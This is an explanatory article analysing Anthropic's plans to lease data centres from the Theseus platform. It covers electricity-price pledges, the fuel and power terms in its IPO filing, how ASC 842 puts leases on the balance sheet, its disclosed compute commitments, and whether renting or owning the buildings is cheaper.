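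A data centre can raise electricity prices in two ways. It may need a new substation or transmission line, and utilities often spread such costs over all their customers. According to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, customers in seven states served by PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, are paying for $4.4bn of transmission upgrades made for data centres between 2022 and 2024. A data centre also adds to demand, so more expensive power stations have to run and the wholesale price rises for everyone.

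Anthropic will pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, through higher monthly electricity charges. Its promise on power supply is looser, saying only that it will "work to" bring enough new generation online to match its needs. Until that happens, it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises prices, and will cover the increase. It is also investing in systems that cut its power use when demand peaks.

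These commitments apply directly to data centres that Anthropic develops with partners for its own work, and the joint release extends them to the Theseus sites by name. For capacity it leases in existing data centres, Anthropic says only that it is exploring ways to deal with the effect on prices.

### How anyone could measure an increase

The cost of grid upgrades is easier to work out, since the utility knows what it spent. But a new line may also serve other customers, so someone has to decide how much of its cost to attribute to Anthropic. Paying for upgrades through monthly charges also takes years. If a utility spends $300m and recovers it evenly over 20 years, but the site closes after ten, $150m is left unpaid, before interest. Other customers could have to pay it unless the contract includes a minimum charge or an exit fee.

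The effect of scarcity is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe what prices would have been without the data centre. Willison's *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers* cites a Bloomberg analysis that found wholesale power near data centres cost up to 267% more than five years earlier. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data centres from everything else that changed. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara (2026) reviewed research on American electricity prices, which rose more than twice as fast as inflation for households in 2025. They attribute the increases to several causes that differ by region, including the cost of strengthening and expanding the grid, rather than to demand alone.

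An analyst would therefore have to simulate the market twice, with the data centre and without it. Suppose other customers in a region use 10 GW on average, and the simulated wholesale price is $52 per megawatt-hour with a 1 GW data centre and $50 without it. The other customers use 87.6 million megawatt-hours a year, so they pay about $175m more a year. The data centre's own power costs about $456m a year. If a different model put the price effect at $3 instead of $2, Anthropic would owe a further $88m a year. Many households' rates also follow wholesale prices only slowly, so the experts would have to settle when the increase reaches their bills.

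The calculation is even harder when several data centres arrive in the same region. Suppose either of two sites would raise the price by $1 on its own, but together they raise it by $4 because the region runs short of cheap power. If each owner pays for the increase its site would have caused alone, they cover only $2 of the $4. If each pays for the increase its site adds once the other is running, they pay $3 each, or $6 in total. Anthropic hasn't said how it would split such an increase with the owners of nearby data centres.

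### Who would check

Anthropic has not named an auditor or a method for estimating price effects, and it has not promised to publish its estimates. State regulators approve most utilities' rates, so they should see at least some of the payments for grid upgrades. But the estimates could remain private to Anthropic, the utilities and the experts it works with. A household that thinks the estimate for its area is too low has no obvious way to challenge it.

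Willison, a software developer, thought Anthropic seemed to be tackling the problem directly, but was waiting for energy experts to judge whether the plan would work. Jacobs, an analyst at the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, is much more sceptical of the industry as a whole. In *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not* (2026), he dismisses its assurances as "words, not promises". He points out that no single politician or regulator has the authority to keep all data centre costs off consumers' bills, though utilities and data centre companies could do a lot on their own. Anthropic's pledge is more specific than a general assurance, but Jacobs's point about authority applies to it too.

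Utilities don't seem to have commented publicly on Anthropic's pledge. Many have joined a similar one from the White House, which President Trump first announced with technology companies in March 2026. By late July, its signatories included 23 governors and at least 187 companies, among them 55 utilities such as Duke Energy and Southern Co. (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*). The White House pledge is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism (Worland, 2026, *Understanding The Fraught Politics Of Powering AI*). *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026) reported that Congress was working on legal protections that same week. Such a law could give regulators power over costs that Anthropic now covers by choice.

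### Power terms in the IPO filing

Anthropic's contracts with power and data centre companies bind it more firmly than the pledge does. Anthropic has accepted the terms below elsewhere, but there is no public evidence that any of them applies to Theseus.

According to Global Data Center Hub, the 20-year power and data centre arrangements in the October filing have annual escalators, which are clauses that raise the price every year. At an assumed 3% a year, an annual payment that starts at $100m would reach $175m in the twentieth year, and the total would be $2.7bn instead of $2bn.

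Some of the planned sites will have their own gas-fired power plants, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel, with no cap on the price. The amended filing of 2 November also passes related charges on to Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026).

An uncapped fuel bill is probably only a modest risk for Anthropic. If generating a megawatt-hour takes 8 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas, a plant supplying 1 GW all year burns about 70 million MMBtu. A rise in the gas price from $4 to $8 per MMBtu would cost Anthropic an extra $280m a year, about 3% of the $8.5bn that Epoch AI gives as the yearly cost of owning and running a gigawatt of servers.

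A gas shortage would hurt Anthropic more than a high gas price. The computing equipment in a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $18m a day whether or not it has power, based on Van Nieuwerburgh's prices and Epoch AI's rates. Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026) identifies pipeline capacity, more than the gas itself, as the company's main worry. Local regulation makes on-site generation feasible only in some places, so data centres that rely on it cluster in the same areas. Anthropic expects them to compete there for gas and pipelines, according to Hong's *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (2026).

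This competition could also raise heating bills. Anthropic's pledge covers electricity prices but doesn't mention gas. Worland (2026) observes in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* that the company has also said little about the climate effects of relying on gas.

Anthropic may be buying power equipment itself, even though it rents its data centres. The Financial Times reported that it had agreed in late September to take over orders for 1.7 GW of gas generators from OnePWR Solutions, a Texan supplier, for about $3.4bn, or about seven times Anthropic's capital expenditure in the first half of 2026. Hong adds that the generators should become available within two years and that the deal includes the engineering and construction skills to install them. Neither company responded to Hong's questions, and EconoTimes found nothing in the filing that ties the fuel terms to this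 purchase.

The filing also includes Anthropic's guarantee of up to $500m for power that a colocation provider, a company that rents out space in its data centres, has contracted to buy. If the provider doesn't pay, the seller can seek payment from Anthropic. Google gives Anthropic similar credit support at Hawesville.

### What a tenant controls

A tenant that signs before construction can influence almost everything about the building. At a Theseus site, Anthropic can presumably specify how much power and cooling each rack gets and how the halls connect, much as an owner would. It has less freedom after construction, because a tenant normally needs the landlord's consent for major alterations and may have to pay for them through a higher rent, as TeraWulf's tenant does at Lake Mariner.

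If Theseus supplies only shells, Anthropic will also choose the accelerators. A customer that buys finished compute largely has to take the chips its provider offers. Leasing the building separately lets Anthropic delay that choice, as it plans to do under Anthropic Direct. Over a 20-year lease with five-year chip leases, it would equip the building four times and could change supplier at each replacement. The building limits that choice, though, because its power supply is fixed and future machines may need more cooling than its pipes can provide.

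Anthropic remains responsible for the security of its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without Anthropic's permission or safeguards. The weights are easier to protect in a building with a single tenant than in a shared one, because Anthropic can set the rules for entry and no other customer's staff work nearby. But Theseus will operate the data centres, and technicians who maintain power and cooling may need to enter the halls. Encryption and locked cabinets reduce the risk from people inside the building. The August announcement doesn't mention security, so we don't know whether Anthropic will employ the guards, vet the landlord's staff or have the right to exclude someone.

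Relying on an outside operator also exposes Anthropic to mistakes it can't fix itself. Data centre leases commonly reduce the rent after a power or cooling failure, but the reduction covers only part of the loss. At Hawesville's average rent of $2.4m per megawatt a year, a one-gigawatt shell costs about $6.6m a day. Refunding all of that for a day's outage would cover little more than a third of the $18m that the idle equipment costs, and none of the lost sales. Anthropic could negotiate larger penalties or the right to replace a poor operator, though a landlord would want something in return.

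### When the lease ends

Unlike an owner, a tenant needs an agreement to stay in its building after the lease ends. Anthropic has renewal options at Hawesville, but the Theseus partners haven't disclosed any renewal terms. An option at a rent fixed in advance would protect Anthropic if powered sites became scarcer, while an option at the market rent would guarantee only the space. Without an option, Anthropic would have to negotiate while its machines were still in the halls. Moving them would be slow and expensive, but the landlord would also have few other potential tenants for such a specialised building.

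The landlord keeps the residual value, which is what the building is worth when the lease ends. That money is so far away that it is worth much less today. Suppose the invented 100 MW shell that cost $1.2bn is still worth $800m after 20 years. For an investor who requires a return of 8% a year, that $800m is worth about $172m today.

A landlord that expects to recover this sum can also charge less rent. To earn 8% on the $1.2bn, it would need a level annual rent, after running costs, of about $122m if the building were worthless at the end, but only $105m if it could sell the building for $800m. Landlords competing for tenants would pass on some of that saving. If the building proved to be worth much less, the landlord would bear the loss. Anthropic would share in the final value only if it took some of the minority equity in a project or negotiated a right to buy the building.

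Anthropic may still help create some of the value that the landlord keeps. It has pledged to pay for the grid upgrades that a new site needs, and these make the land much more valuable. Unless the lease provides otherwise, Theseus could let the connected site to a new tenant after Anthropic leaves.

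## Does the rent show up on Anthropic's balance sheet?

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a particular day. Anthropic's will show the rent on a Theseus data centre as a liability only once the building is ready for use. Until then, a signed lease appears only in the notes that explain the company's accounts. AI developers sign leases years before the buildings open, so the notes can include much larger sums than the balance sheet.

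American companies follow a lease standard called ASC 842, which public companies have had to apply since 2019. Before then, a tenant could keep most building leases off its balance sheet. An airline that rented its planes looked much less indebted than one that had borrowed to buy them, though both had to make payments for years.

For most leases, Anthropic has little choice about whether the rent appears as a liability or as a commitment in a note, because that depends on whether the lease has started. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, however, in July 2026 treated the reporting of a 20-year lease as one of the choices that Anthropic's prospectus would reveal.

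### When a promise of rent becomes a liability

If Anthropic has only agreed to look for sites with Macquarie and GIC, it has no lease to report. Once it signs a binding lease on a future building, it must disclose the lease in the notes if the sum is significant.

A lease goes on the tenant's balance sheet at commencement, when the landlord gives the tenant access to the space. If a landlord hands over a hall in January so that the tenant can install its machines, but charges no rent until April, the lease commences in January. Halls that open at different times can have different commencement dates, so the Hawesville lease should reach Anthropic's balance sheet in stages, from late 2027 to the first half of 2028.

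At commencement the tenant records a lease liability, the present value of the rent it still owes, and a right-of-use asset, which represents its right to occupy the building. The two usually start at about the same size. At a discount rate of 7% a year, for example, $90 due in a year has a present value of about $84. The formula for spreading a purchase price over equal yearly charges, turned round, gives the liability for a level rent, where r is the discount rate and n the length of the lease in years:

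lease liability = yearly rent × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

In the invented example of a 100 MW building, the rent is $90m a year for 20 years, or $1.8bn in total. At 7%, the formula gives a liability of $90m × 10.594, or about $953m. The other $847m is in effect interest. Of the first year's rent, $67m covers interest and $23m reduces the liability to $930m. After ten years the tenant still owes $632m.

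The size of the liability depends heavily on the discount rate. A tenant is supposed to use the rate of return built into the lease, but it usually can't work this out without knowing what the landlord expects the building to be worth when the lease ends. If it can't, it uses the rate at which it could borrow a similar sum against collateral for a similar period. At 5% the liability in the example would be $1.12bn, and at 9% it would be $822m. A tenant with weaker credit borrows at a higher rate, so it reports a smaller liability for the same rent.

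If the $90m grew by a fixed 3% a year, the total rent would be $2.42bn and the liability $1.2bn. If increases follow inflation instead, the tenant leaves future inflation out of the liability and records the extra rent as a cost when it arises. The tenant also leaves out charges that depend on use, such as electricity or the uncapped fuel bills at Anthropic's gas-powered sites. Renewal options count only if the tenant is reasonably certain to use them, so the two five-year options at Hawesville probably add nothing for now.

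A one-gigawatt Theseus campus would have a much larger effect. If rent started at $1.8m per megawatt a year, the estimate for Hawesville, and rose 3% a year, Anthropic would owe about $48bn over 20 years. Discounted at 7%, that would be recorded as a liability of about $24bn. Part of the rent might pay for running the site, and tenants can account for such services separately, which would reduce the liability.

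### Operating and finance leases

Some leases are close to a purchase on credit. ASC 842 calls these finance leases and the rest operating leases. A lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of these conditions at commencement:

- The tenant will own the asset when the lease ends.
- The tenant has an option to buy the asset and is reasonably certain to use it.
- The lease covers most of the asset's remaining economic life. Companies commonly take this to mean 75% or more.
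- The present value of the rent, plus any final value that the tenant guarantees, comes to nearly all of the asset's fair value, which companies commonly take to mean at least 90%.
- The asset is so specialised that the landlord will have no other use for it at the end of the lease.

Operating and finance leases both go on the balance sheet, although a company may leave out leases of 12 months or less. The two kinds differ mainly in how the tenant reports the cost. With an operating lease, the tenant in the example reports rent of $90m every year. With a finance lease, it writes off the right-of-use asset evenly, at about $48m a year, and reports interest on the liability separately.

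| Year of the lease | Liability at year end | Yearly cost, operating lease | Yearly cost, finance lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $930m | $90m | $114m |
| 10 | $632m | $90m | $95m |
| 20 | 0 | $90m | $54m |

The total cost and the cash paid are both $1.8bn, whether the lease is classed as a finance lease or an operating lease. A finance lease reduces profit more in the first 11 years, but reported operating profit is higher because interest is deducted after it. Lenders usually count finance leases as debt, whereas many loan agreements treat operating leases differently.

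The lease in the example would probably be an operating lease. The tenant gets neither ownership nor an option to buy, and the 20-year term covers two thirds of the building's 30-year life. The rent has a present value of $953m, or 79% of the $1.2bn the building cost. But if the rent rose by 3% a year, its present value would reach $1.2bn and the lease would be a finance lease.

The rent is higher at Hawesville. Estimates for the campus put the rent's present value at about $9.5bn, or $8bn after deducting 15% for running costs, which is more than the $6bn TeraWulf plans to raise to build it. But the test compares the rent with the building's fair value, and a fully let campus should sell for more than it cost, so these figures don't settle the matter. Even so, Anthropic may well end up with finance leases on some of its buildings.

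Leases on accelerators are more likely to be finance leases. If a GPU lasts six years at most, a five-year lease covers at least 83% of its useful life.

#### Does "purpose-built" mean specialised?

The planned purpose-built Theseus sites seem to meet the condition on specialised assets, but that condition covers only buildings the landlord would have no other use for when the lease ends. A building would qualify if the contract stopped the landlord from letting it to anyone else, or if converting it would cost too much to make a new tenant worthwhile.

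Few other tenants could replace Anthropic, but Theseus would still have land, a grid connection and a large building. Other AI developers and cloud providers need similar halls, and after 20 years Theseus would have to replace much of the cooling and electrical equipment whoever the tenant was.

Theseus's buildings are probably not so specialised that they would be worthless after Anthropic left, so whether the contracts are finance leases will depend more on the rent. If Theseus did expect a building to be worthless by then, it would need to charge a higher rent, which would probably make the contract a finance lease anyway.

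### When the building itself appears on the tenant's accounts

A tenant has to record a building as its own before moving in if it controls the building during construction. A tenant commonly gains control by owning the land, unless it has first leased the land to the developer for most of the building's life. It also has control if it has the right to buy the unfinished building at any time, or if the contract lets the landlord demand payment for all work done so far and the landlord could not put the building to another use.

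Halfway through construction of the $1.2bn building, a tenant that controlled it would report an asset of about $600m and a similar amount owed to whoever had paid for the work. When the building was finished, the tenant would have to show that it had really sold it to the landlord before it could treat the arrangement as an ordinary lease. If the new lease were a finance lease, the transaction would not count as a sale and the building would stay in the tenant's accounts.

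Helping Theseus find and develop sites is not enough to give Anthropic control of a building under construction. Anthropic could have control if it bought the land itself or promised to pay the landlord's costs after cancelling a project. The partners haven't published any such terms.

#### Consolidating the landlord

Consolidation goes further, since a company that consolidates another adds all of the other's assets and debts to its own accounts. A company usually consolidates another because it holds most of the votes. Macquarie's funds and GIC own Theseus, so on votes alone Anthropic has no reason to consolidate it.

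Separate rules cover variable interest entities, which are companies whose shareholders have put in too little money to absorb the likely losses or lack real control. A special-purpose vehicle that borrows most of its money and has one tenant might be one. Another company must consolidate a variable interest entity if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's results and stands to bear significant losses or receive significant gains.

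Paying a normal rent doesn't usually create that kind of exposure. Anthropic might be exposed if it guaranteed the landlord's debt, promised to cover the shortfall if the building is worth too little when the lease ends, or had an option to buy the building at a fixed price. It would also be exposed if it took a minority stake in a project. But Anthropic would still need the power to make the important decisions, such as how to run the site or when to sell it. If unrelated partners had to agree on all of those decisions, no single partner would have that power.

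Anthropic will probably not have to consolidate the landlord, because two experienced investors own the platform and Theseus operates the sites. If it did in the example, its balance sheet would show the $1.2bn building, the landlord's $900m loan and the $300m that belongs to the outside owners. The lease liability would disappear, because Anthropic would be paying rent to a company within its own accounts. A small stake without control would normally appear as an investment on a single line.

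### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic's leases that had not yet started grew from about $50.2bn at the end of 2025 to $321.4bn on 30 June 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. They are due to start between 2026 and 2028. These figures come from the October filing. The June figure predates the announcement of Theseus by almost six weeks.

The same filing also lists purchase commitments, which are binding promises to buy services later. These rose from $54.6bn to $265.6bn over the six months and run for one to 20 years. They include minimum spending on cloud computing.

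A cloud contract is usually a service, not a lease, because a lease gives the customer control of particular machines for a set time. A provider that can move Anthropic's work to other machines keeps that control. If the provider reserved a cluster for Anthropic alone and had no practical right to swap the machines, the agreement could contain a lease even if it were called a cloud service.

After June, Anthropic signed or amended agreements that added about $245bn of minimum obligations. These presumably include the Hawesville lease, which Anthropic signed on 6 July. Much of the rest may be the $125.2bn of rent for Anthropic Direct.

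The October filing left the overall total blank. An amendment on 2 November gave it as $895.4bn, covering purchase commitments and leases signed "as of and after September 30", almost all of them for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9bn. The final prospectus has the same figure (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments*).

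Anthropic's $900.9bn of compute commitments run to 2045. Anthropic has to pay $70.7bn in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6bn by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all of the remaining $449bn falls between 2031 and 2045. At a 7% discount rate, and assuming even payments within each period, the commitments have a present value of roughly $600bn. The true figure is probably higher, because several of the large cloud contracts end well before 2045.

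Any binding Theseus lease signed before the November filings should be in the total, but the published accounts of the prospectus don't identify one. The payment dates faintly suggest that the total doesn't include a very large amount of Theseus rent, though it may include some. A 20-year lease on a building that opened in 2029 would run until 2049, so a very large amount of rent would leave a noticeable sum to pay after 2045.

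### Why the published totals differ

In October, reporters who wanted a total had to add up the contracts described in the filing. Tully got $630bn from seven service agreements and equipment leases. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475bn of cloud purchases and "as much as $750 billion" with chip leases. The upper figure would fit $475bn of cloud purchases, $125.2bn of Anthropic Direct rent and the top of a separate $125bn to $150bn estimate for Google's TPUs, though Kahn doesn't give this calculation.

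Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800bn. At the low end, Forlini's headline had Anthropic planning to spend "up to" $567bn. The wording suggests that even this total includes money Anthropic might not have to pay.

Some of the contracts are much firmer than others. Anthropic could spend up to $120.5bn with SpaceXAI by 2029, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic estimates the cost of the extra TPU capacity but leaves it out of its table of commitments, because the cost depends on how much capacity arrives and on what terms. Zinner (2026) therefore warns in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* against treating the sum of the disclosed amounts as what Anthropic must pay regardless of use.

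The official measures overlap as well, as Global Data Center Hub points out. An agreement signed in spring and enlarged in October can appear in both the June figures and the later additions, and one contract can include both leases and services. The figures also have different dates. Between June and September, Anthropic paid some of what it owed, and some leases probably started, which would remove them from the list of leases not yet started.

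The June leases, the June purchase commitments and the later $245bn add up to $832bn. This is close to Mowshowitz's total but below the official $895.4bn, even though overlaps should make the sum too high. Anthropic may have signed or enlarged other agreements in the meantime. Its minimum spending with Google, for instance, rose from $114.5bn in the October filing to $121.3bn a week later. The official total may also include leases already under way, while the June figure covered only leases that had not started.

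The official total includes both firm and conditional commitments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8bn of it, nearly a quarter, comes from agreements that a party can already terminate or that still depend on conditions, such as the supplier obtaining financing, facilities or official approval. Without those agreements, the total is about $682bn. Anthropic expects to pay another $150bn to $175bn under agreements with no fixed value. Adding the top of that range to the official total gives about $1.07tn.

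$682bn and $1.07tn can therefore both be defensible on the same day. For most purposes, the $900.9bn in the final prospectus is the best figure to use because Anthropic calculated it from the contracts themselves, but a defensible figure could be lower or higher.

### How far "off-balance-sheet" is accurate

The phrase is accurate only until a lease starts. If everything goes to plan, all $321.4bn of leases on the June list will have started by the end of 2028. The liability they add will be smaller than their total rent. At a 7% discount rate, a five-year lease with level payments starts with a liability of about 82% of its total rent, and a 20-year lease with about 53%. If all the June leases run for between five and 20 years, they would add roughly $170bn to $265bn as they start, before any repayments.

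For cloud services the phrase remains accurate throughout the contract. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $276.2bn with Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined, about 31% of the total on 2 November. Unless those contracts contain leases, Anthropic will record the cost as it receives the service. An unpaid bill is a liability, but the minimum spending for later years stays in the notes.

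As long as Anthropic doesn't consolidate Theseus, the landlord's loan to build a Theseus site won't appear on Anthropic's balance sheet, but the rent that repays it will. In the example, the landlord borrows $900m and the tenant records a liability of $953m, so the tenant's liability is larger than the loan it avoided by renting.

In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a debt deal of about $36bn in which a special-purpose vehicle would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, in a structure "reported as intended to be off-balance-sheet". The vehicle's debt can stay off Anthropic's balance sheet, but Anthropic would normally have to record its own lease liability once it could use the chips. Under the plan, Broadcom would support the chips' residual value for the senior lenders, and Anthropic wouldn't include Broadcom's guarantee in the total it uses to test for a finance lease.

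Some of the rent may turn from a lease liability into ordinary debt. Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42bn of notes in place of cash for the quarterly fees on equipment it leases to Anthropic. The notes usually carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, as Rijo found in the exhibits. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it, so a $1bn fee deferred for three years at the lower rate would become a debt of about $1.31bn.

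Commitments in the notes to the accounts are public, and a careful lender will take them into account. The European Central Bank estimated that large technology companies had more than $4tn of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026. It warned that these can have much the same economic effect as debt, according to EconoTimes. The warning applies well to rent that Anthropic can't cancel, but less well where Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice or the supplier has yet to build anything.

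The balance sheet can also overstate what a company will have to pay. Cape Fear Advisors found in the November prospectus that Anthropic reported a liability of $130.5bn at the end of September for convertible notes held by Amazon. The notes are worth that much because Amazon can exchange them for shares that have risen enormously in value. Zinner puts the loans themselves at $6.2bn, and they carry no interest.

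## How much capital does renting spare Anthropic, and why does it rent?

Anthropic has enough money to build some data centres itself. It held $122bn in cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to Tully. Much of that came from a funding round in late May, which raised $65bn at a valuation of $965bn (Anthropic, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company had $146.6bn available on 30 September, including a credit line.

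The stock market listing brought in much more. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced 956 million of its own shares at $83 each, or about $79bn before fees. The whole offering came to $81bn, but about $2bn of that went to existing shareholders. By the time the sale closed two days later, the banks had taken up an option on another 147 million shares, which raised Anthropic's proceeds to $91.6bn. Anthropic (2026) also announced that seven technology companies had bought $26bn of shares privately.

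*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117bn after fees. Of this, $12.5bn replaces money that Google and the chip maker AMD had already promised to provide later. Adding the $117bn to the September figure gives roughly $260bn, though part of that is credit and Anthropic has kept spending since.

Anthropic's business produces far less cash than its investors have supplied. Tully found that operations brought in $3.93bn in the first half of 2026, which left about $3.45bn after capital expenditure of $482m.

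### What a gigawatt would take

At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41bn per gigawatt, $260bn would build about six gigawatts, or only the shells for 20. Operating cash flow at its early-2026 rate would take more than five years to pay for one gigawatt. A building programme would therefore have to use investors' money, and Anthropic already has $70.7bn of commitments due in the year to September 2027.

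Anthropic's deals suggest that $41bn is about right. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that lenders had committed $34.5bn for more than 1 GW of TPU systems that Anthropic will lease. They had also lent $15.2bn for five sites with 1.43 GW of power for computers, or $10.6bn per gigawatt. If that debt covers 80% of the cost, the shells cost about $13bn per gigawatt, which matches Van Nieuwerburgh's breakdown.

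Renting may save Anthropic less capital than the full price of a building, because an owner can borrow part of that price. The table assumes that lenders would provide 70% of the cost if Anthropic borrowed.

| Arrangement for 1 GW | Anthropic's own money before opening | Anthropic's borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Own everything, without debt | $41bn | None |
| Own everything, with debt | $12.3bn | $28.7bn |
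| Lease the shell, buy the equipment without debt | $28bn | None |
| Own the shell with debt, lease the equipment | $3.9bn | $9.1bn |
| Lease both | Up to $1.95bn, if it takes a minority stake in the shell | None, but it owes rent |

Renting a shell from Theseus spares Anthropic $13bn per gigawatt if it would otherwise have paid entirely in cash, or $3.9bn if it would have borrowed the rest. A minority stake in the project would reduce either figure. Leasing the equipment, which Anthropic does through other companies, spares it more than twice as much as leasing the shell.

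Renting also preserves less of Anthropic's ability to borrow than it seems to, because a lender that would have worried about a $9.1bn building loan will also worry about 20 years of rent.

### Owning and renting the same building

At a discount rate of 5%, twenty years of rent on the hypothetical 100 MW building is worth $1.12bn today, about $80m less than the $1.2bn an owner has to spend before the building opens. At 7% the rent is worth $953m, about $250m less than the owner's spending, and at 12% it is worth $672m, about $530m less.

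Renting isn't necessarily cheaper, because an owner still has the building after 20 years. The rent alone would give the landlord a return of only about 4.2% a year, less than the 6% interest on its loan, so the landlord must expect the building to be worth something at the end.

A fair comparison therefore deducts the residual value from the cost of owning. Suppose again that the building is worth $800m after 20 years.

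| Discount rate | Rent, in today's money | Residual value, in today's money | Cost of owning after deducting it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,122m | $302m | $898m | Owning, by about $220m |
| 7% | $953m | $207m | $993m | Renting, by about $40m |
| 12% | $672m | $83m | $1,117m | Renting, by about $440m |

Owning and renting cost the same at a discount rate of about 6.7%, which is also the landlord's yearly return on the whole building. Anthropic should rent if the money would earn or save it more than 6.7% a year elsewhere, and own if not. The table slightly understates the cost of owning because it ignores that the owner pays for construction perhaps a year before opening, on average. At 7%, that adds $84m. The table also leaves out tax, which favours whichever company has profits it can offset with the building's depreciation.

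The result depends heavily on the discount rate. Rent that Anthropic can't cancel is much like a loan repayment, so the rate at which it could borrow is a sensible choice. Epoch AI lists three interest rates on debts that Anthropic's payments should ultimately repay. Lenders accepted 5.75% on $24bn of TPU debt that Broadcom supports. They wanted 8.5% on another $4.5bn, which has no such support and is repaid last. Bonds for Lake Mariner, which Anthropic will use through Fluidstack, pay 7.75%. So 5% looks too low for Anthropic, and 7% or 8% is more realistic.

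A rate of 12% is closer to the return shareholders might want from a risky company. Applying it to the rent makes renting look better than it is, because the rent is much less uncertain than Anthropic's profits. The residual value, however, is very uncertain. If we discount the rent at 7% and the residual value at 12%, renting is cheaper by about $160m.

### What Anthropic has said

The joint release from Macquarie gives the only public reasons for Theseus itself: demand for Claude is growing and requires a lot of new compute, Macquarie knows how to develop, finance and operate large digital infrastructure, and GIC has long invested in infrastructure. These are reasons to choose Macquarie and GIC as partners, but the release doesn't compare renting with owning.

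Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closer to stating a general preference in a December 2025 interview, when he said he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center" because revenue adds to profit and a data centre is a cost (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Rent is also a cost, so the remark is better evidence of caution about spending than of a view on who should own the building.

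The IPO filing describes a more specific strategy of securing buildings early and leaving the accelerators until later. Anthropic usually orders compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub, while a new site can wait years for a grid connection. Accelerators ordered along with the building could therefore sit unused in a warehouse. On Van Nieuwerburgh's prices and Epoch AI's yearly rates, the equipment for one gigawatt costs about $6.7bn a year even when idle, and better chips might be on sale by the time the building opens.

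This is a good reason to arrange the building and the chips separately, but a weaker reason to rent the building, because an owner could also build the shell first and order the chips later. The only advantage of renting here is that someone else's money is tied up while the shell is being built.

Anthropic also expects "long-term economic advantages" from Anthropic Direct, according to Forlini. Another aim is to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it. The comparison is with buying finished compute, and recent results show why Anthropic wants an alternative. Compute costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 58% in the third, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). About half of the $9.9bn bill was for short-term compute, which the company says costs "significantly more" than similar capacity on multi-year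 contracts.

Rijo reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter to a loss of $567m in the third, which it blamed on this short-term compute and a $2bn charge for matching donations. Based on Cape Fear Advisors' prices, the $5bn of short-term compute would have cost roughly $1.3bn to $2.5bn on long contracts. Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute as dedicated data centres open.

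Anthropic has explained fairly well why it wants dedicated buildings, but has said little about why other companies should own them. The remaining reasons for renting are mostly inferences.

### Is the money better spent on chips and research?

Investors will finance a building that has a long lease, but few would lend against a research programme. It therefore makes sense for Anthropic to spend its shareholders' money on research and let infrastructure funds pay for buildings. Anthropic said in May that the $65bn would go towards safety research, products and more compute. That fits this argument but doesn't rule out buying property.

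The return on compute looks high. Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third. These are averages, though, and the next dollar may bring in less. Revenue also has to cover staff and other expenses. Compute requires a shell as well as chips, so we can't use the ratio to decide which of the two Anthropic should own.

The argument for renting was strongest in November 2025, when Anthropic announced its $50bn plan with Fluidstack. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then below $9bn, according to Epoch AI, so it could hardly have paid for the programme itself. Others later raised nearly $50bn of debt, so Anthropic didn't have to raise the purchase price. Epoch AI treats that debt as a test of whether investors would lend against an AI company's future growth.

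By August 2026 Anthropic was no longer short of money. It agreed to rent from Theseus less than three months after raising $65bn. At May's valuation, it could have paid for a one-gigawatt shell by selling about 1.3% of the company. Anthropic needs a large reserve, partly because it may want still more compute, as Mowshowitz and others expect, and partly to reassure its landlords and lenders. But short-term investments probably earn less than the 6.7% at which owning the hypothetical building breaks even, so holding that money while paying a landlord's profit has a cost.

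### Do specialists build faster?

The speed gained by renting may be worth more to Anthropic than any saving on the buildings. Epoch AI argues that several developers working in parallel can deliver capacity sooner than one company finding and developing every site itself. Each developer already controls scarce resources such as a power connection, permits, equipment and a construction team. Companies including TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 are developing the five sites behind the Fluidstack plan, which range from 168 MW to 430 MW.

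The argument is convincing for developers that already have land with power. It applies less clearly to Theseus, which still had to look for sites in August. Macquarie's sale of Aligned Data Centers presumably includes the sites and staff, so Theseus may get experience from its owners but no grid connections.

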